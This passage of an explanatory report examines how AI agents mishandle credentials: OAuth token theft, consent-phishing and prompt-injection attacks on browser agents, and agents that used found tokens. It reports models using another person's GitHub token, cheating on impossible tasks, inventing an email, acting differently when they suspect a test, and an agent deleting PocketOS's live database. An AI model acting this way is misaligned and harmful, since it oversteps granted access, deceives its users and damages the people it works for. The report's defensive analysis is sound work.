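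| Scopes | "Allow All"; neither company has published the list | Enough to export Salesforce records; email in some connected Google accounts |
| Where the tokens were | Apparently in Context.ai's AWS environment | In or connected to the Drift platform |
| How the attacker got them | By breaking into that environment, on Context.ai's account | By breaching Salesloft; Google's report doesn't say how |
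| What they opened | The employee's Google account, then Vercel's systems and customers' secrets | Customer records and support cases, including credentials, and a very small number of mailboxes |
| Who revoked them | Not stated, though Google reportedly deleted the application's account | Salesloft and Salesforce on 20 August; Google revoked the email tokens after a further finding |

The first estimate of the damage was too low in both cases. Salesloft initially said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature on 9 August, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A company that had secured only its Salesforce connection would have left its other Drift connections exposed.

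AI companies may also hand their users' tokens to a shared service. Slides for a 2025 talk at the security conference Black Hat describe "token managers" that handle OAuth for agent developers. Context.ai's feature also relied on an outside service to act in other applications, though the company didn't say in its statement whether that service held the tokens. A shared store may be better protected than one a developer builds alone, but an intruder who gets in can take many customers' tokens at once.

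### Why a new password may leave a token valid

An application that has a token doesn't need the user's password, so changing the password has no effect on the token unless the provider has linked the two.

Winser and Chun (2016) announced in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* that changing a Google password would revoke tokens that give applications access to a work mailbox. The current rule, in Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, covers access and refresh tokens with mail scopes but exempts applications built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool. It also lets some open mail connections continue until the access token expires, usually after an hour. A token that covers only files or a calendar falls outside this rule and may keep working after a password change.

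A password change should therefore revoke the token from an "Allow All" grant that includes email, while a narrower grant for files might survive. The reliable step is to remove the application in the account's settings, which immediately invalidates all its tokens, according to Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant*. Nango, which sells software for connecting applications, also notes that Google's refresh tokens expire after six months without use, which ends forgotten grants but doesn't stop a thief who keeps using a token.

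### Agents that approve access themselves

An attacker can also get a token without breaking into anything, through consent phishing. The attacker registers an application with a provider and persuades a signed-in user to approve it on the provider's real consent screen. A browser agent can give that approval in the user's place. The address is genuine and the user is already signed in, so password managers and passkeys don't prevent the attack.

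In 2025, SquareX, a browser-security company, demonstrated an attack in which Perplexity's Comet gave a hostile application access to a user's business email and Google Drive (*Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers*). According to the company's announcement, carried by Security Boulevard (2025), Comet was doing a research task at the time, and the access let attackers take every file in the account, including those colleagues had shared. The announcement gives no success rate, and SquareX sells a product meant to stop such attacks.

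In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026), at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, measured how often agents approve such requests. In one test, the user asked an agent to summarise a page where an attacker had planted text that presented an access request as a step in the work. The attacker could write on the page but had no access to the user's account. The request was on a separate site where the user was signed in. In a second test, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the planted text gave an address where the service would send the account's billing events.

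Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the open-source Browser Use program. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, 53 of which were access approvals. When harmless text replaced the planted text, they completed it in none of 92 runs. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen showed a permission code containing the word "privileged".

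Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs when it was told that only the user's task could authorise access. The same instruction cut approvals to 1 in 10 on another version of the pages, which used the words "OAuth consent" and labelled the planted text as untrusted. A developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

Hossen then moved the check to the service that receives the approval. Before each run, the service got a list of the applications and accounts that the user's task authorised, and it refused anything else. The agents still tried to complete the action in all 70 attack runs, and the service refused every time. It allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. In a harder case, the user named one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong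 account in all five runs, and the service refused it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and never submitted the wrong account.

These results show that a check outside the model can work when it has the right list, but not how a real provider would obtain that list. Hossen's program recognised only two forms of request, and a real provider would also have to know that an agent was using the session. The test service had no login step, issued no real tokens and did not require an administrator's approval. Each group of runs was small, and results varied with the planted text. A less direct version, placed in small print, succeeded in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of 10 on GPT-5.4.

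Evidence on newer models is limited. Wu and colleagues included a few sites in *ScamWorld* whose consent screens requested more access than the task needed. The six models tested approved these requests 0 to 60 per cent of the time, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 40 per cent. With so few sites, one decision changes a model's rate by about 20 percentage points, so the ranking means little. But the problem evidently persists in models newer than those Hossen tested.

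### Full mailbox access or one label

Suppose a user wants an AI tool to collect electricity bills from email each month. The user could grant full access to the mailbox, or read-only access to a label that contains just the bills. Either would be enough for the task, but someone who stole the token would get the whole mailbox in the first case and only the bills in the second.

| What the thief could do | Full mailbox access | Read-only access to one label |
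|---|---|---|
| Read the electricity bills | Yes, including the name, address and customer number | Yes, including the same details |
| Read other messages | Yes, including old ones that contain passwords or keys | No |
| Read sign-in codes and reset links | Yes | No, unless a mail filter puts them under the label |
| Send messages as the user | Yes | No |
| Delete security warnings | Yes | No |
| Take over other accounts | Those that rely on email for resets or codes | None directly, though the bills could help with impersonation |

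Read-only access offers little protection if it covers the whole mailbox, because a thief could still read password reset links. Restricting which messages the tool can read matters more here than preventing it from writing.

The single-label grant is partly hypothetical, because Google's general guide to OAuth doesn't describe a scope limited to one label. An intermediary program could read the mailbox and pass on only the labelled messages, but it would then hold the broad token that a thief wants. If bills are forwarded to a separate mailbox, even a token with full access to that mailbox exposes only the bills.

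### Defences and their limits

**Narrow scopes** would probably have helped most at Vercel, since a token limited to creating documents should not have given access to the employee's whole account. Google advises developers to ask for each permission when the user needs it, for example requesting calendar access only when someone clicks to add an event. This works better for an application with a fixed purpose than for a general agent, which might be asked to do anything across someone's applications. Developers of general agents have a reason to request every permission at the start, and users who want the agent to work have a reason to agree.

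**Short lifetimes** limit how long a thief can use a token, but an access token that expires after an hour gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. According to the guide *Access Token Lifetime*, a service may be unable to cancel some access tokens directly, so it makes them short-lived and can refuse to renew them. Someone still has to notice the theft, and at Drift, twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the first mass revocation.

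The grant itself can also expire. A draft standard from the IETF, which maintains the internet's technical standards, describes authorisations that end on a date set by the user or the provider, after which the refresh token stops working. Google already applies a seven-day limit to most applications that are still in testing. A similar limit might have shortened the Drift theft, but the attacker was reading email by the second day.

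**Tokens bound to a device** would be harder to use elsewhere, like the cookies that Chrome ties to a computer. For a tool like Context.ai's, the device would be the company's server, and each request would need proof from a private key held there. A thief who copied both the token and the key could still use the token elsewhere, and an intruder who still controlled the server could make requests from it. Binding also doesn't stop consent phishing, because the token is issued to the hostile application, which can supply the proof itself.

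**Administrator approval** could have stopped the Vercel employee from granting access alone. Google also lets administrators restrict which permissions applications may receive. But approval only helps if the administrator recognises the risk, and companies had deliberately connected Drift as a legitimate business tool. Attackers can still steal tokens from an application after it is approved. People using personal accounts usually have no administrator to review the access they grant.

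**A rule that agents may not grant authorisations** addresses the consent-screen attack, but not the thefts from Context.ai and Drift, where the access already existed. The rule must be enforced outside the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often ignored Hossen's instruction. Even then, the agent can pass the attacker's request on to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that Hossen's check blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. A user who trusted that answer might open the consent screen and grant the access.

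## Keys found while running code: agents that used credentials nobody gave them

Agents have also misused credentials even without an attacker, by using keys they found during ordinary work. The clearest published examples come from Anthropic staff.

### A GitHub token and a Slack token at Anthropic

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let employees use unfinished versions for everyday work and collected hundreds of their observations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, lists two cases in which the model "acted irresponsibly in acquiring authentication tokens".

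In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub, but the model was not signed in. Instead of asking the user to sign in, it searched and found a GitHub personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system. Such a token lets a program act as a particular user. The model used the token, "which it was aware belonged to a different user". GitHub normally attributes work done with a token to its owner, so the change could have appeared to be that person's work.

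In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to question a Slack bot in a public channel from its user's account. This case is less clear-cut because Anthropic had intentionally given the model broad permissions and the account belonged to the person it was working for. But broad access to a computer doesn't obviously include permission to post under someone's name.

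Anthropic also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, monitor about 10 per cent of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The monitor found occasional incidents of the same kind. Anthropic doesn't say how many, so the card is good evidence that the behaviour occurred in real work but little evidence of how often. Software engineers probably have more keys on their computers than most people do.

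### Where a code-running agent finds secrets

A program that a user starts can usually read whatever that user can read, without the user approving each file or key separately. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ambient authority", a term from older security research. An agent that runs commands has the same access, and it often has good reason to look in places where people keep secrets.

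| Place | Why a secret may be there | How an agent may come across it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Programs read their keys from them at startup | Commands the agent runs inherit them, and some print them when reporting a fault |
| Configuration files | They hold a database password or API key next to ordinary settings | The agent opens the file to check a setting |
| Command history | Someone once typed a password as part of a command | The agent looks up how a person last ran a program |
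| Logs and printed output | A developer recorded a sign-in to find out why it had failed | The agent reads the log to diagnose an error |
| Saved browser profiles | The browser keeps cookies and saved logins on disk | The agent searches the user's files or opens the browser with that profile |

Printing a token is riskier when an agent runs the code. A developer who prints a token on their own screen is usually the only person who sees it, but when an agent runs the same code, the output goes into the model's context. The model can then repeat the token or use it in a later command, even if it wasn't searching for secrets.

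### Leaks in 520 agent skills

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, such as working with Google documents. They examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credentials, then checked whether the code passed a credential to a log, a file or a web request. They ran each of the remaining 3,156 skills with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake keys. Markers in the keys let them trace any leak to a particular skill. Each skill ran three times under ordinary conditions and three times with planted text in the material it read.

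Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907, which had sent credentials only where their stated purpose required. The remaining 520, or 3.1 per cent of the sample, leaked credentials. The researchers attributed 437 to careless developers and judged 83 to be malicious. At the same rate, about 5,200 skills in the whole marketplace would leak credentials.

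The carelessly written skills had 1,371 flaws, and 1,007 of them (73.5 per cent) exposed secrets through printed or logged output. In many cases, the developer had added a debugging message and forgotten to remove it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token.

Another 249 flaws were secrets written directly into the published files. One web-scraping skill came with a session cookie already filled in, so everyone who installed it also received the cookie. A further 110 passed secrets in ways that other programs on the computer could observe, and five left them in places such as command history or temporary files.

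The researchers say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their own test results. In those tests, 283 skills leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs, a safer figure for leaks without an attacker. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and were confirmed because they leaked when planted text was present.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted development in 72 per cent of the cases with secrets in the published files. They suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits. That may be true, but they don't report how common AI assistance was among skills that leaked nothing, so the study can't show that assistants made leaks more likely.

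The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them. One part of the paper reports that developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases with secrets in published files, but another reports that the secrets were removed from all 107 affected repositories. The paper gives no repair rate for skills that print secrets, the largest group.

Removing a key from a file doesn't cancel it. Chen and colleagues found the same secrets in more than 50 independent copies of the repaired projects, so the owners also need to revoke them.

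### Does a working key look like permission?

One explanation for the GitHub case is that developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model that finds a way around obstacles completes more of them. A key in a file usually isn't labeled with who may use it and for what. The service accepts the key, the task moves forward, and the model may never have learned to stop when it lacks permission.

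Anthropic's other findings partly support this. The company reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.6 and found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. It also saw no sign that the model was pursuing an unexpected goal of its own. In a separate test on coding problems that could not be solved honestly, Opus 4.6 cheated on 50 per cent of them. When Anthropic told it to report impossible tasks and not to cheat, the rate fell to 23 per cent.

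But in the GitHub case, by Anthropic's account, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply mistook access for permission. Finishing the task apparently mattered more than who owned the token. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "overly agentic", but its account of the incidents doesn't trace them to any particular part of training, so the link to task rewards remains an inference.

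A clear rule in the prompt should help a lot if the model is confused about what it may use, but it will be less reliable if the model understands the rule and gives it too little weight. Anthropic found that prompting fixed some of the excess initiative in coding, and it changed Claude Code to reduce the problem. In tasks where the model operated a graphical interface, telling Opus 4.6 not to improvise didn't help, although it had worked on earlier models.

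For those interface tasks, Anthropic made the intended solution impossible and left an obviously illegitimate shortcut available, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take such shortcuts, but it more often worked around the obstacle in other ways the user hadn't approved. For example, when it couldn't find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes made one up and sent that.

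So the model seems to identify some uses of a credential as off limits, at least when the test makes them obvious. A token in a work folder is a harder case, because it may be there for an innocent reason.

### How a found token deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, two months after Anthropic published its warning about Opus 4.6, an agent running that model in the coding tool Cursor deleted the company's live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

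The most detailed account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to a summary posted on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's system, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It then looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

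Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains. PocketOS hadn't realised that it could also delete live storage. The agent sent one request, Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost reservations and new sign-ups they needed for the weekend, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the missing data from disaster backups at another site, so early headlines about the loss of the backups were correct only about the copies on the volume.

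Railway's response supports Crane's complaint about the missing safeguard. The company added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also records that Railway helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, and describes the token as too broad.

The agent's reasons are less certain. Crane published an explanation in which the agent admitted that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. Cursor's record of the session would be better evidence. Crane also has a reason to stress his suppliers' failings, since his company had left the token where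 the agent could read it.

If Crane has the order of events right, the agent planned the deletion before it found the token. That makes its choice worse, because it went looking for a credential that would let it do something destructive when it could have reported the mismatch and waited.

The agent's choice and the token's permissions were still separate failures, and fixing either would probably have saved the data.

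| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent stops at the mismatch and asks | No deletion, though the overpowered token stays in the file for another agent or a thief to find |
| The token works only for domains | Railway refuses the deletion, though the agent could still disrupt the company's web addresses |
| The token is stored where the agent can't read it | The deletion fails unless the agent finds another key |
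| Railway asks for confirmation or delays the deletion | A person has a chance to cancel it |
| PocketOS has a recent backup somewhere else | The deletion succeeds, but PocketOS can restore its data without waiting for Railway |

Confirmation is the weakest of these if the agent can give it. A second request to confirm would not have helped, because the agent could probably have sent it with the same token. The confirmation has to reach a person through a channel that the agent doesn't control. A delay works only if someone notices in time, but it doesn't require anyone to read a warning carefully in the middle of a task.

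In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, and the incident doesn't show that it was unusually destructive. Even a low rate of such actions can produce serious accidents when many people use a model, and a token with unrestricted access makes each accident more damaging.

### Lower rates in newer models

Anthropic has since measured how often its models use things they find outside their permitted workspace. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping the sandbox.

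Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often five models used credentials or files outside the sandbox. The rate was 39 per cent of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5, 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large, although 3.1 per cent of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56.

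These results probably also apply to the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable.

The test doesn't measure how often a model takes someone's key in ordinary work. It combined credentials with other files, and most scenarios gave the model no legitimate way to succeed, whereas real tasks usually offer one, such as asking the user to sign in. The five published rates cover only Anthropic's models. They also leave out Opus 4.6, so they don't show how much has changed since the GitHub and PocketOS cases.

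A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements from a different set of tests. Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of those transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

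Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though the complaint is reasonable. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files more than six times as often. The comparison isn't exact because the two measurements come from different tests, but it suggests that Anthropic changed something besides the models' ability to spot a test.

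In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Sandbox results were much better in November, but Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, not "very low".

### Keys meant for the agent

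A 3 per cent rate is too high when one request can delete a database, so developers also need to limit what an agent can find. The simplest step is to give the agent its own account on the computer, with only the files and keys its work requires. If the agent has its own GitHub token, limited to one project, it has less reason to search for another, and GitHub's records show which changes it made.

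OpenAI's advice to start an agent's browser without environment variables similarly aims to keep keys stored in those variables away from the agent. It doesn't protect keys in files, and some programs won't run without their variables. A developer can run those programs separately and let the agent send them requests, as it would to a credential broker. The programs must still limit which requests they accept, because hiding a key from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it.

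Chen and colleagues similarly recommend giving the model and the code that skills run separate memory and network access. They also want the software around the model to remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. This should catch many API keys, because services often give them a distinctive format. It would miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it wouldn't stop a command from using a key without printing it.

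Developers can also search a folder for secrets before giving an agent access to it, or before publishing it as a skill. They should revoke any key that turns up in the wrong place, since they may not know who has already copied it. In the GitHub case, revoking the misplaced token would have made it useless to the model and to anyone else who had found it.

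## Payment pages: fake shops, unapproved orders and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A password manager can check a site's address before it fills in a login. But a saved card number has to work at any shop, so a browser can offer it on a fake checkout page as easily as on a real one.

An agent can also spend money without seeing a card number. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, and anyone using the signed-in account can order with it.

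### Guardio's fake Walmart shop

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a test of Perplexity's Comet, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in August. Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop with product listings and a checkout. In this scenario, the scammer controls only the shop, and the user reaches it through, for example, a misleading advert. Comet had an address and card details saved.

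The researchers opened the shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch. They planted no instructions for the agent. In the worst runs, Comet found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the saved address and card, and completed the order without asking. Google Safe Browsing was active in Comet but didn't block the site.

Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't report the number of trials or how often each outcome occurred. Sometimes Comet refused because the site looked suspicious, sometimes it asked the user to finish the checkout, and sometimes it paid. The Hacker News writes that Comet stopped only occasionally, which makes the purchases sound more common than they do in Guardio's account.

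When reporters at the technology site iTnews tried Comet, it filled a cart but wouldn't check out with payment details or personal information, according to *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*. Comet was supposed to have this limit, so Guardio's different result suggests that it didn't always hold. The two tests may also have used different shops or versions of Comet.

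Guardio sells protection against scams, and without a count its test can't show how often Comet would pay. But a scammer doesn't need a high rate. If agents paid on one visit in ten, a fake shop with 1,000 agent visits would collect about 100 sets of card details. A user whose agent visited five such shops would have about a 41 per cent chance of having their card details stolen (1 − 0.9⁵).

It is unclear whether a newer agent would still buy from this shop. Guardio's later study, *AgenticBlabbering*, repeats the warning about agents that work in a browser with the user's saved details. *ScamWorld* probably provides the most useful evidence on recent models. The agents it tested usually stopped with a warning, but the models and sites differ too much for a direct comparison with Comet.

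Asking the user to confirm the payment would have helped less here than in most attacks, because the user had already accepted the shop as genuine. If the agent had only asked whether to buy the watch, the user would probably have said yes. Showing the site's address and age, along with the total price, would have given the user a better chance of noticing the fraud.

### How Atlas ordered through Amazon's own assistant

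OpenAI's now-retired Atlas couldn't click the final purchase button, a firmer limit than Comet's. Zenity, the security company that took over a 1Password account through Comet, found a way around this. According to SecurityWeek, its researchers steered Atlas to Amazon, where the agent added items to a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas then told Rufus, the shopping assistant built into Amazon's site, to place the order.

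The order relied on a signed-in Amazon account with a saved payment method, so the attacker didn't need the card number or the Amazon password. Zenity reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report.

OpenAI's restriction applied only to Atlas clicking the button. It didn't cover typing a message to a shopping assistant, which is usually harmless. It also didn't apply to Rufus, which Amazon had built to help signed-in customers shop and which worked under Amazon's rules. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* notes that Rufus could even buy an item automatically when its price reached a level the customer had set.

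Amazon received the message through the customer's own session. Unless Amazon could tell that an agent had typed it, Rufus had no basis for treating it differently from a request by the customer. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy": a program that uses its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. The credential manager in Malla and Siby's experiment failed in a similar way.

OpenAI could also forbid its agent to ask other assistants to buy things, but it would then have to recognise every such assistant on every shop's site, along with ordinary emails and chat messages that a shop might accept as orders. A rule is easier to enforce at a point that every order must pass through. For example, Amazon could require the customer to use their phone to approve any order to a new address, whether the order was placed with a button or through Rufus. The card issuer could apply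 a similar check to the payment.

Amazon has since merged Rufus into Alexa for Shopping, according to the newsletter Trusted Agents' *Situation Room Update*. The new assistant can build carts from past orders and schedule recurring purchases. If an agent could instruct it as Atlas did Rufus, one message might set up orders that continue after the agent's task ends.

### Amazon's claims and Perplexity's defence

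In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the customer wanted the agent to shop, but Amazon objected. The dispute is about whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into the customer's account on someone else's website.

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify Comet's agent in its user-agent string, a label that browsers send with their requests, so Amazon could not use that label to recognise and block the agent. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter in late 2025 and sued that November.

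Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but companies can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

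Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells adverts and has its own shopping assistant, while Perplexity needs access to large shops if people are to shop with its agent.

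Perplexity argues in its defence that the customer chose to use the agent. Its opening brief on appeal, described in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), argued that an agent directed to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a web browser.

### The rulings from March to December 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

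Her reasoning followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an older case in which a company kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. On this view, a website can revoke a company's permission even if the account holder still consents.

Two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction within about a week, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March. On 4 August, a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction and returned the case to Judge Chesney.

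The panel decided that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a customer gives Comet a shopping task, the agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the customer's computer carries out on Amazon's site. On the evidence the panel had, Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

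The panel also read "whoever" in the law to mean a person. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, it called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. McCarthy, who had strongly criticised the March ruling, adds that the judges worried about a reading that could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

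The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. It considered the argument that Comet might miss the best price or product weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. That judgement was about the evidence in this case and doesn't contradict Brave's and Zenity's demonstrations on Comet.

The ruling is narrow. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for breach of contract or other civil wrongs, and it left open a different result for agents that have more autonomy or contact a website's servers directly. Cooley advises developers that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't route its requests through the user's computer.

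A remote browser exposes fewer of the user's credentials, but its requests to the shop come from the AI company's computers. A company that chooses this safer design could therefore face a stronger claim under the CFAA.

Customers aren't fully protected either. The panel said in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers. He says people can't research their permission to visit every website, but Amazon had made its objection to this agent very clear.

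Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its complaint and now says that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the disputed statement is about how Comet's requests reach Amazon, it concerns the central issue in the August ruling. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so its objection isn't limited to Perplexity.

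Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, she indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). A claim about employees would avoid the panel's objection that an agent isn't a person.

Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. This may be because the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, but this is a guess. The ruling only lets Amazon try to prove these claims. No court has yet given a final judgment, and the March injunction is no longer in force.

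### Payment credentials made for agents

A user can limit what an agent spends without waiting for a court ruling or trusting the model. The simplest tool is a **single-use card**, a substitute number that the bank or card company links to the real account and that stops working after one purchase. A fake shop that collects the number can still take the first payment, but it can't reuse or sell the number.

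A **limited payment token** has more conditions, working only at a named shop, up to a set amount and until a set time. A payment company issues it as a substitute for the user's real card details, which stay with the company. When the shop submits the token, the company checks the request against these conditions before releasing any money. This check happens outside the model, so planted text can't make the company skip it.

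When OpenAI added purchases to ChatGPT in September 2025, it used an encrypted token for payment details and required the user to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). Fortune expected that users might later let the agent buy without checking with them first. The token's limits would then matter much more, because nobody would review the order before payment.

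A **signed purchase mandate** records what the user has authorised. The user's device signs the record with a private key, and the shop or payment company can check the signature. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, included one type of mandate for an exact cart and another for when the user isn't present. For the second type, the user signs conditions in advance, such as "these shoes, in this size, for less than $100".

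The signature proves that nobody changed the mandate after the user signed it, but not that the user understood it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes how an attacker could plant text on a coupon site so that a shopping agent prepares a misleading cart mandate before the user signs. Its researchers developed the scenario with help from language models, and it isn't evidence of real thefts. But it identifies a real weakness, because the cryptography gives little protection to a person who signs whatever the agent prepares.

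### A 60-dollar order with a stored card and with a token

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for $60, including tax and delivery. The agent could pay with a stored credit card that has $3,000 of available credit, or with a single-use token that works for up to $60 at one named shop until the end of the day.

| What goes wrong | Possible charge with the stored card | Possible charge with the token |
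|---|---|---|
| A fake shop collects the payment details | Up to $3,000 before the user or bank blocks the card | Nothing, because the shop doesn't match |
| The agent adds a $200 speaker at the right shop | $260 | Nothing, because the total is over the cap |
| Someone uses the details again the next week | Whatever credit is left | Nothing, because the token has expired |
| The agent orders the wrong $60 headphones | $60 | $60 |
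| Planted text changes the delivery address | $60 for this order | $60 for this order, unless a mandate also fixes the address |

The token cuts the largest possible charge from $3,000 to $60, but only if all its conditions apply. Without the single-use rule, for example, the shop might be able to charge $60 several times in one day. The limits also make some purchases fail. If delivery raises the total to $64, the payment company refuses the order and the user has to approve a new token.

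A token issued for one shop protects the user better if the user picks that shop from a list the payment company has checked. In Guardio's test, the user was already on the fake Walmart site. If the agent had requested a token for "this shop", the payment company might have issued one for the scammer, provided the scammer could accept payments through that company. The user could then have lost the price of the watch, though not the card number.

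A token would not have stopped Zenity's order on Amazon, because Amazon already had a way to charge the customer. To prevent the order, the user would have had to remove the stored card, or give the agent a separate Amazon account with no payment method, and supply a token only when a purchase was due. That is inconvenient for someone who buys from Amazon every week, so many people would probably leave the card stored.

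### Who pays in the United States

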